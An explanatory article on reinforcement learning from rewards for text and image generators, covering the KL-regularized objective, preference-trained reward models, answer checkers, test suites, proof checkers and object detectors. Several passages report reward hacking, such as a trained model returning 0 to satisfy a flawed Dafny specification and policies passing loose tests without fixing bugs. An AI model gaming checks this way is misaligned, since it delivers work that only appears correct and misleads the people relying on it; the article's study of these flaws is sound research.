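# Reinforcement learning from reward signals in language, multimodal and image-generating models

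## What it means to train a generative model on a reward

A generative model is a neural network that produces text, images or other media, usually in response to a prompt. Developers first train it to imitate a very large collection of existing examples, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until its outputs resemble the examples. Reinforcement learning from a reward normally comes after this stage. The model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to make chatbots follow instructions and get better at mathematics and programming, and to make image generators produce pictures that people like better or that match the prompt more exactly.

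The model being trained is the *policy*, written π. It assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y for a prompt x. Each output's score is its *reward*, r(x, y). One round of training takes a batch of prompts, samples one or more outputs for each from the policy, scores them, and updates the weights. The next round samples from the updated policy. Training this way requires a means of scoring the sampled outputs, but no one has to know the ideal output in advance.

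### Goals that people can judge but not demonstrate

For some tasks, there are no demonstrations to imitate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a way to train behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate, such as moving a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. Their example is teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. It is unclear how to write a formula that rewards a backflip, but anyone can watch two clips, each a second or two long, and say which looks more like one. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to train the robot.

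Summaries are different, because people can write them and have written millions. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why imitation still falls short. First, training a model to predict human text does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. Second, it pushes the model to reproduce all the human examples, including the bad ones. Third, the model learns only to continue human text, but in use it must continue its own, and quality can degrade. The researchers trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Human judges preferred its summaries to those written by the posters themselves 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely imitative model ten times the size. Part of the gain came from the reward-trained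 models writing longer summaries, but correcting for length reduced the preference for them by only about five percentage points.

For images, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) uses file size as a goal. Prompting can't achieve this, because captions on the web rarely mention file size and so an image generator can't learn from them what "a small file" means. But the goal is easy to score, since a program can compress the finished picture and measure its size.

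Human judgement is too slow and expensive to score every sample in a long training run, so developers use a substitute that a computer can evaluate. It may be a *reward model*, which is a network trained on human judgements to predict which output people would prefer, or a program that tests a stated condition. Either is a *proxy reward*, the quantity that training raises as a stand-in for what people want. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives an example of the gap between a proxy reward and what people want. Tan trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets its formal specification. One task's specification failed to describe the task and required only that the answer be zero or greater. The trained model's solution returned 0, and the verifier correctly passed it.

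### How the models produce an output, and where chance enters

Training on a reward requires some randomness in how the model generates outputs, because if a prompt always led to the same output, there would be no better or worse alternative to learn from. The three main kinds of model differ in where this randomness comes in.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the prompt and everything written so far, the network computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one accordingly, appends it, and the network runs again. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the probability of a whole answer as the product

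$$\pi(y \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the t-th. Chance enters at every token, and one early draw can send the rest of the answer somewhere else. Each factor is a number the network has computed, so the probability of a finished answer is available exactly. (A multimodal model that reads images and answers in text works the same way, with the image as part of x.)

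A diffusion model starts from an image of pure random noise and removes the noise over many steps. It learned to do this in its original training, from real images with noise added. At each step of generation, it takes the current noisy image, the prompt and the step number, and predicts the average of the possible slightly cleaner images. In the samplers that Black and colleagues describe as the most popular, the next image is a random draw from a bell curve around that prediction, with a spread set in advance for each step. The probability of the final image is hard to compute because countless sequences of intermediate images could have led to it. The probability of a single step is easy to compute, so their method treats each step as a decision with its own probability.

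A flow-matching model also travels from noise to an image, but it learns a velocity: the direction and speed in which each noisy image should change. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, give the training recipe in its common form. Mix a real image $x_0$ with a noise image $x_1$ in the proportions 1−t and t, and train the network to predict the difference $x_1-x_0$ from the mixture. To generate, one draws a noise image and follows the velocity back in small steps. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) writes a step as

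$$x_{i+1}=x_i+(t_{i+1}-t_i)\,v_\theta(x_i;t_i,c),$$

with c for the prompt and time running from 1 down to 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model that Liu and colleagues trained, takes 40 such steps by default. Nothing in the formula is random. Once the starting noise is drawn, the picture is settled, which is awkward for a method that learns by trying alternatives.

However, the difference lies more in the sampling procedure than in the networks. *GLASS Flows* (2025) describes how the same trained network, whether a flow or diffusion model, can generate images either along the deterministic path or with fresh noise at each step.

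### The objective

If a generative model is trained only to maximise its average reward, the optimal solution is to give its single highest-scoring output every time, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and a model that could write only the one best text would be useless as a generator. They list earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks in which training on reward alone made the text less fluent and less varied.

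The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before reward training. The objective is then

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. The second term is the *KL penalty*. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when policy and reference agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the price. In practice Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted β times that logarithm from the reward of each output, so an output that the policy had made ten times as likely as before lost about 2.3β.

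They used the penalty to keep the outputs varied and within the range where the reward model's predictions are still useful. In their experiments on style, the penalty was also part of the task, because they asked people to judge only whether a continuation was, say, cheerful, and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

Liu and colleagues use the same objective for images, summing the divergence over the generation steps. Tan turned off the divergence penalty (equivalent to β = 0) in his runs, and some recent work on long mathematical reasoning drops it as needlessly conservative.

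### The ideal solution

For any β above zero, the policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Take the reference probability of each output, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and divide by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, has a short proof. For a fixed prompt, the objective rearranges into

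$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is optimal when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

If a prompt has two possible outputs, A and B, the reference model might produce A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. A has a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, A keeps its weight of 0.9, while B's becomes 0.1 × e², or about 0.74. Dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, so the ideal policy still produces A more often, even though A has no reward. This policy scores about 0.25 on the objective, while the unchanged reference model scores 0.10. Always producing B scores −0.15, because the penalty of 1.15 exceeds the reward of 1. With β = 0.1, the factor for B is e¹⁰, roughly 22,000, and its probability rises to 0.9996.

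Under this formula, outputs with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, and an output with zero probability in the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the result as the base policy exponentially tilted by the reward. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. The formula applies regardless of where the reward comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states it for both RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a reward model trained on human preferences) and RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program or detector computes by checking a condition).

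When the reward is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the ideal policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers as β shrinks towards zero. In Dymetman's toy case, three correct answers with reference probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 end up at 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and the two wrong answers fall to zero. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, in which case a small β favours whichever available policy is correct more often, even if it gives the same answer most of the time. Dymetman compares two such policies. One is right 93% of the time and spreads its answers much as the ideal policy does. The other is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer in 88% of cases, and it scores higher on the training objective when β is small enough.

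Nobody can skip training by computing π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output. Ziegler and colleagues' model had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their style task asked for continuations of 24 tokens, which makes around 10¹¹³ possible outputs. Training can only adjust the weights in small steps to bring the model closer to π*, based on the outputs it samples.

### Online and offline training

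Training is *online* when the policy learns from outputs it has just produced, and *offline* when it learns from a fixed dataset, which may be written by people or by another model. Offline training is simpler and takes less compute, since all the outputs can be generated and scored in advance. The dataset can also include behaviour that the model would rarely produce by itself. But the dataset stays the same while the policy changes, so it doesn't cover new mistakes that the policy picks up during training.

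Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared offline and online training on one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers and works with fresh or stored pairs, and varied how often the copy that generates the answers received the latest weights. On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, the starting model scored 47.4%, offline DPO 53.7% and fully online DPO 58.7%. Refreshing the generating copy only once every 100 updates gave 58.9%, which matches the fully online score within the error. The gap between offline and online training was much wider for open-ended instructions. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate rose from 27.3% to 53.2% offline and to 83.1% online. At least in these experiments,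 the answers had to come from a recent version of the model, but not from the latest version at every step.

Papers use these terms differently. Ziegler and colleagues use "online" to mean that they kept collecting human labels during training and refitted the reward model to them. Their policy learned from its own fresh samples whether or not they collected new labels. Zhao and colleagues prefer "on-policy" for outputs of the current model and "off-policy" for outputs from any other source, including the model's own earlier versions.

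### How the method spread

The use of deep networks to learn a reward from human comparisons dates from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Ziegler and colleagues extended it to language models in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summarisation in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues to general instruction-following in 2022. In 2023 Black and colleagues trained text-to-image diffusion models on rewards, as did a concurrent project called DPOK. Researchers began training language models on verifiable rewards on a large scale in 2024 and 2025. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each output against others for the same prompt, appeared in 2024, and DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, published in 2025. In May 2025 Liu and colleagues extended GRPO to flow-matching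 image models. Their training raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers that have since built on that work, in video, speech and 3D modelling as well as still images.

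## Reward models learned from human preferences, for text and for images

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every output, but people judge outputs most easily by choosing between two. A reward model learns from many such choices to score each output on its own, usually giving higher scores to the outputs people chose.

### From a choice to a score

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two outputs for it, and a person's choice between them. Developers take a network that can already read such outputs and replace the part that writes words with a small *head* that produces a single number. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an image scorer built this way from Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. The head reads the network's internal state at a marker token at the end of the input. The training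 data were about five million votes from the Arena leaderboard, covering more than 100 image generators.

The network scores the two outputs separately, using the same weights for both. The *Bradley-Terry model*, published by two statisticians in 1952, then says how likely a person is to choose A over B given their scores. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, treat it as the standard formulation:

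$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the scores are equal, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's score is higher by 1, people should choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time.

Training minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

This loss is 0.13 when the chosen output leads by 2, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the chosen output trails by 2. Each pair pushes the scores apart with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the rejected output. That strength is 0.12 for a pair the model already gets right by 2, and 0.88 for one it gets wrong by 2. Mistaken labels also push hard, because the loss treats a careless click the same as a real preference.

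If 100 people compare the same two outputs and 70 choose A, the loss is lowest when A's score is higher than the other output's by log(70/30), or about 0.85. The gap between the scores therefore reflects how the votes split, but not which people were in the minority.

### Only differences count

Scores of 3 and 1 give the same loss as scores of 103 and 101. The added constant can differ for each prompt, because people only compare outputs for the same prompt. A score of 5 on one prompt therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better output than a score of 3 on another.

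Adding a constant c to the reward of every output for a prompt does not change the ideal policy under the training objective in the previous section, because it multiplies each output's weight and the total Z(x) by the same factor, exp(c/β). Comparing two image generators by their average score is also safe if both receive the same prompts. Setting one pass mark for all prompts, or comparing averages over different sets of prompts, is not safe. This is easy to forget with images, where many reward models learn from pairs but are then used to score single pictures, as *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out.

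A single number per output also cannot represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried giving each image several numbers and computing the preference from both images' numbers. With two numbers per image, the model can represent circular preferences among three images. The version with several numbers predicted preferences better in their experiments, but they kept a Bradley-Terry version for uses that need a single score per image, as reinforcement learning normally does.

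### Reward models for text

Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries and Ouyang and colleagues' work on instructions set the pattern for language models, and the image scorers below adopted their method of learning from comparisons. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, describe a design that has since become common, in which the policy and the reward model start from the same pretrained language model, or from close relatives, and are then trained separately. The reward model thus shares much of the policy's knowledge. Training sets vary widely in size. Among the reward models that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines, one learned from 80,000 pairs and another from more than 2.4 million, some labelled by people and some generated by AI.

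RewardBench 2 tests how well reward models recognise a good answer. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them written by real users and not previously published. For most prompts, the model scores four answers, only one of which is right, so guessing gives 25%. Among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average, 84.1% across six skills. It scored 98.4% on rejecting off-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but only 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Most other leading models scored below 60% on precise instructions. One part of the test uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green, because a policy trained on such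 a preference would learn to say "red" every time.

These figures measure correctness, which a program, a panel of models or a human check established for each answer. Agreement with people's votes is lower. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human votes in which one answer had clearly won. The public model picked the winner in 57% of 195 coding pairs, 71% of 120 mathematics pairs and 60% of 376 general pairs. The proprietary model scored 74%, 88% and 74%. Random guessing would score 50%. The PPE benchmark has separate parts for human preference and correctness, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

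Users also want different responses to the same prompt. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses in different styles for each prompt and tested whether reward models could rank them to suit different users' preferences. The best of 24 models picked the right response 49.27% of the time.

### Scorers for images

Most early image scorers build on CLIP, a network that turns images and captions into lists of numbers (*features*) that can be compared directly. The similarity between an image's features and a caption's is itself a rough score for how well the image and caption match.

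The LAION aesthetic predictor, which is older than the preference datasets, is a small network that uses CLIP's features of a picture to estimate how highly people would rate its looks. According to *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), its training data comes from AVA, which has ratings of photographs, and Simulacra, which has ratings of generated images. Each rating is an absolute score for a single picture, so training doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model. The predictor also ignores the prompt, so a picture of a cat gets the same score even if the user asked for a dog.

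For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected comparisons instead. They hired annotators to rate images for how well they matched the prompt, for visual faults and for harmfulness, and then to rank the four to nine images made for each prompt. Ranking nine images gives up to 36 pairs, and the 8,878 prompts, which came from real users, gave 136,892 pairs in total. The scorer uses BLIP, a relative of CLIP in which the text and image features interact before the head computes a score. It overfitted quickly, so the researchers had to freeze part of the network. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 prompts raised its accuracy only from 63% to 65%.

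PickScore relies on people who wanted the pictures for themselves. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a free web application in which a user writes a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. The application replaces the rejected image with a new one and the user chooses again. They fine-tuned a large CLIP model on 583,747 of these choices, from 4,375 users, in under an hour on eight GPUs. For a tie, the training target is a 50% chance for each image. The dataset is uneven, though: Wu and colleagues found that about 35% of its examples come from prompts repeated more than 50 times. (Kirstain and colleagues gave such examples less weight in training.)

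Wu and colleagues' own scorer, HPSv2, is also a fine-tuned CLIP. They wanted to reduce two biases in the earlier datasets, which contained images mostly from Stable Diffusion and prompts full of stock phrases. In one widely used collection of user prompts, about 15% named the same artist, Greg Rutkowski. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite these prompts as plain sentences, and used images from nine generators as well as real photographs. Fifty-seven paid workers made 798,090 choices between images.

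In its successor, *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model. They collected 1.17 million comparisons, which include high-quality photographs and images from newer generators, and had 9 to 19 annotators judge most pairs. Annotators first had to match professional artists' verdicts on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The model outputs a mean score and an uncertainty for each image, and the loss averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the score distributions these define, which makes it less sensitive to doubtful labels. That change added 0.6 points of accuracy on their test set. Using a larger network helped far more. With the new data, CLIP reached 63.5%, below the 65.3% of HPSv2, while Qwen2-VL reached 66.3% with 2 billion parameters and 76.9% with 7 billion.

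In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision-language model on about 236,000 judgements of images, videos and answers to questions about them. The resulting model, UnifiedReward, can still generate text and gives its verdict in words, either as a score for one output or as a statement of which of two is better. This makes it similar to the prompted judge models in the next section.

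In 2026 researchers also began to build strong scorers from image generators. Most current generators work on a compressed version of the picture, called a *latent*, and decode it into pixels only at the end. A scorer that reads latents can skip the decoding. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds one such scorer, DiNa-LRM, from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. DiNa-LRM learns from latents with added noise because the generator itself works on noisy input. Noise hides the differences between two pictures, so the model treats preferences as less certain when there is more noise. Yang and colleagues' DiT-Reward uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and adds very little noise. It averages the network's internal features over the whole picture at four depths and passes the result to a small head. It scores pictures 1.65 times as fast as HPSv3, but only if the generator being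 trained uses the same kind of latent.

### How often the scorers agree with people, and people with one another

The usual test measures how often a scorer gives the higher score to the image that people chose, using pairs it was not trained on. The table gives these percentages on the test sets of four datasets, including HPDv2 and HPDv3, which were used to train HPSv2 and HPSv3. Yang and colleagues compiled most of the figures. Those for UnifiedReward and DiNa-LRM come from Liu, Yang and colleagues, and those in the last row come from the papers that introduced each dataset.

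| Scorer | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 72.0 | 83.1 | – | 63.8 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 65.1 | 66.8 |
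| DiNa-LRM | 75.0 | 82.1 | – | 60.3 |
| DiT-Reward | 77.6 | 85.6 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| One person against another | – | 78.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 |

The Pick-a-Pic test allows ties and gives half a point when only the scorer or only the user marks a tie, so random guessing scores 56.8%. The aesthetic predictor does no better than random guessing on this test, but it beats ImageReward on HPDv2 even though it doesn't take the prompt as input. This suggests that people made many of the choices in HPDv2 based on how the images looked.

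Small differences in the table mean little. The HPSv3 paper reports 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic, but Yang and colleagues measured 65.1% when they ran the released model under the test's official rules. The Pick-a-Pic test set has only 500 pairs, so any score on it has a standard error of about two points. Some test sets also contain mistakes. *RubricRM* (2026) found mismatched images and wrong preference labels in GenAI-Bench, another common benchmark, and filtered them out.

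How much people agree depends largely on which pairs they see. Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, and the researchers themselves 71.2%. In Wu and colleagues' HPDv2, the average is 78.1%, but agreement varies with the generators being compared. Annotators agreed on 93% of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but on only 65% of pairs comparing it with its predecessor, version 1.4. A test set with many lopsided pairs therefore raises both human agreement and scorers' accuracy. HPSv3's training data are also weighted toward clear cases, because Ma and colleagues kept only annotated pairs on which confidence in the annotators' agreement was above 95%.

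Several scorers beat the last row, and Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's 70.5% "superhuman". One reason is that a scorer that has learned the average taste can beat a typical individual without detecting anything that people miss. If 80% of people prefer A to B, a scorer that always picks A will be right 80% of the time, but two people chosen at random will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). In HPDv2, a single person matches the annotators' averaged ranking 85.0% of the time, more often than HPSv2 matches the test labels. The other reason is specific to Pick-a-Pic, where the human judges were friends and colleagues of the researchers and had to guess what a stranger wanted from a short prompt. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that their claim covers only judges who don't know the user's intentions.

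### Biases that exist before any optimisation

Agreement on 77% of pairs would be less of a problem if the remaining errors were random. Several are systematic.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scorers based on CLIP and BLIP mark down images for containing more detail than the prompt mentions. They approximate CLIP's score as

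$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}},$$

where I(v;t) is the information that the image and the text share, and I(t) and I(v) are the total information in each. Take a prompt with 10 units of information and a plain image that also has 10, of which 8 match the prompt. The score is 0.8. A richer image with 20 units, 9 of which match, scores only 0.64, although it covers more of the prompt.

To test this, they added a third image to pairs from Pick-a-Pic. A language model added detail to the user's prompt, and a recent generator drew the result. CLIP scored this image above the one the user had preferred in only 53% of cases, ImageReward in 58%, HPSv2 in 72%, and PickScore, which is also based on CLIP, in 75%. These results support the argument in the case of CLIP and ImageReward. They are weaker evidence about human taste, because Ba and colleagues assumed that the detailed image was better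 and did not count votes on it. The scorers they trained to correct the bias put the detailed image first every time, as the training labels required. On the original pairs, however, these scorers matched users' choices only 65% to 66% of the time, compared with 75% for PickScore.

A scorer can also be good on one criterion and bad on another. Zhou and colleagues report results on MJ-Bench, which tests each criterion separately. Leaving out ties, HPS-v2.1 (an update of HPSv2) picked the better match to the prompt in 70% of pairs, but the safe image in only 41%. ImageReward picked the safe image 39% of the time, even though its annotators had rated images for harmfulness. HPS-v2.1 got 93.5% of the pairs on visual faults right, but this kind of result depends heavily on the examples. On pairs assembled by Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement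 Learning*, HPS preferred the image without faults only 53% of the time. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often picks a more attractive image than plain CLIP does, sometimes one that matches the prompt less well.

The preferences a scorer learns also depend on who labelled its training data. Of the 57 people who labelled HPDv2, 37 were between 25 and 35 years old, and Wu and colleagues list the team's possible biases among the dataset's limitations. Pick-a-Pic has thousands of users, but PickScore learns a single score for all of them. Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses this to fit separate rewards for the 631 users with the most comparisons, testing each on 50 choices held back from training.

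Finally, scorers go out of date. PickScore's accuracy falls from 80% on HPDv2 to 66% on HPDv3, which has images from newer generators. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) used several scorers to choose the best of many images from four generators and measured how well the chosen images matched their prompts. Apart from the paper's own scorer, the ranking changed with the generator, and a scorer near the top for one generator could be in the middle for another. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the generator, so a scorer that is accurate for a policy's images at first may become less so during training.

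## Rewards from checkers, detectors and judge models

A program can test whether the answer to an equation is 12 or whether a picture contains four giraffes. The result can serve directly as the reward, so training for such goals doesn't need a model of people's preferences. For goals that no program can test, developers can ask a general-purpose model to grade the output.

### Matching a final answer

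For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the checker is usually a short program that extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program doesn't examine the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a valid derivation.

These checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. For example, a checker may not recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three of these checkers on responses from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, 78% on a harder dataset and less than 60% on general science questions. *TinyV* (2025) reports that 38.5% of the responses one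 checker marked wrong were right. That is a share of the rejected responses, so it can be high even if the checker accepts most right answers.

Checkers can reject correct answers for trivial reasons. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and ran four checkers on them. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one checker's failures, and a full stop at the end of an expression could cause a rejection. Real responses don't contain these variants at the same rates, so the figures don't show how often rewards are wrong in training. Xin also found that one checker accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative difference of 0.01%. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. When the correct answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted every off-by-one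 answer it judged.

If errors are random, their effect on the reward is easy to calculate. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a right one. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}.$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. On the MATH-500 problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J, which is 1 minus the sum of these two error rates, was 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

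Random errors in rewards mostly slow learning. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when they reversed 30%. Errors that depend on some feature of the response are more dangerous, because the policy can learn to produce that feature.

Combining rule-based and model-based checkers can help. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck only the responses that the rules had rejected. This raised the trained policy's average score on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer.

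### Running tests

A checker scores code by running the program on test inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. The score doesn't reflect how the program behaves on other inputs or whether the code is readable.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how weak tests affect reinforcement learning. Zhang trained the same small model on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, using either the original tests (about three per problem) or an extended set (about 105 per problem) as the reward. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extended tests and found that 48% were actually wrong. Even so, the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points on new problems. The experiment covered only models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps.

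Adding tests can introduce new errors, because some generated tests are wrong. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), stricter tests cut the share of wrong programs accepted from 20.28% to 3.00%, but they also cut the share of correct programs accepted from 100% to 80.52%. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026), about 10% of the generated tests that had passed a filter were still invalid. The damage depends on how the reward combines the tests. If 4 out of 40 tests are invalid and a correct program fails only those four, an all-or-nothing reward gives it 0, while a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed gives it 0.9. Partial credit trained better models in that paper's experiments, although it also rewards wrong programs that pass most of the tests.

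For larger software tasks, the tests may not match the instructions. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes tasks built from real code changes on GitHub in which the tests checked something unrelated to the request or required the program to reproduce a typo. Other tests are too loose. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) strengthened 4,909 of 5,351 test suites and compared training on the same tasks with the old and new tests. By step 250, the policy trained with the old tests had mastered 40.9% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% for the policy trained with the new ones, because attempts that did not fix the bug no longer passed.

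### Checking proofs and formats

A proof checker such as Lean gives a much stronger guarantee. Its core program, the kernel, checks every step, so a proof that passes establishes the formal statement. The kernel does not check whether the statement expresses what its author meant, and Tan's program returning 0 is an example of that mismatch. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on five sets of Lean problems and their variants, which raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them backed by a machine-checked proof of the fault. Some faults come from Lean's conventions, such as 2 − 3 equalling 0 for natural numbers and division by zero giving 0. Others come from contradictory assumptions, from which any statement can be proved.

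*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tests for such contradictions by replacing a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) instead used a GPT-6 Astra agent to search for flaws in the published results that its Lean proof assumed. The agent found one published claim that was faithfully formalised but false, and one formal statement that didn't match its source.

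A format reward checks only the form of an output, for example whether it is valid JSON. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained language models to turn descriptions of business processes into diagrams. An output that their software could not convert into a diagram received zero or a negative reward, depending on the experiment. For valid outputs, the reward combined 38 automatic measures of syntax, readability and agreement with the description. Giving these three dimensions equal weight worked best. Extra weight on one dimension did not improve it, and sometimes the model converged on a narrow, low-quality pattern. The negative reward was essential for one of the two models and made no difference to the other.

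### Detectors for images

In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues used two checkable goals to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The GenEval reward relies on an object detector, a neural network that finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each one. The software counts the boxes, identifies the colours and infers from the boxes' positions whether, say, the bench is to the left of the bear. For counting, Liu and colleagues set the reward to

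$$r = 1-\frac{|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects in the picture and $N_{\text{ref}}$ the number in the prompt. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the picture has three, the reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Five giraffes also score 0.75, and one giraffe scores 0.25. Nine would score −0.25, since the formula has no lower limit. For prompts about colour or position, the picture earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right.

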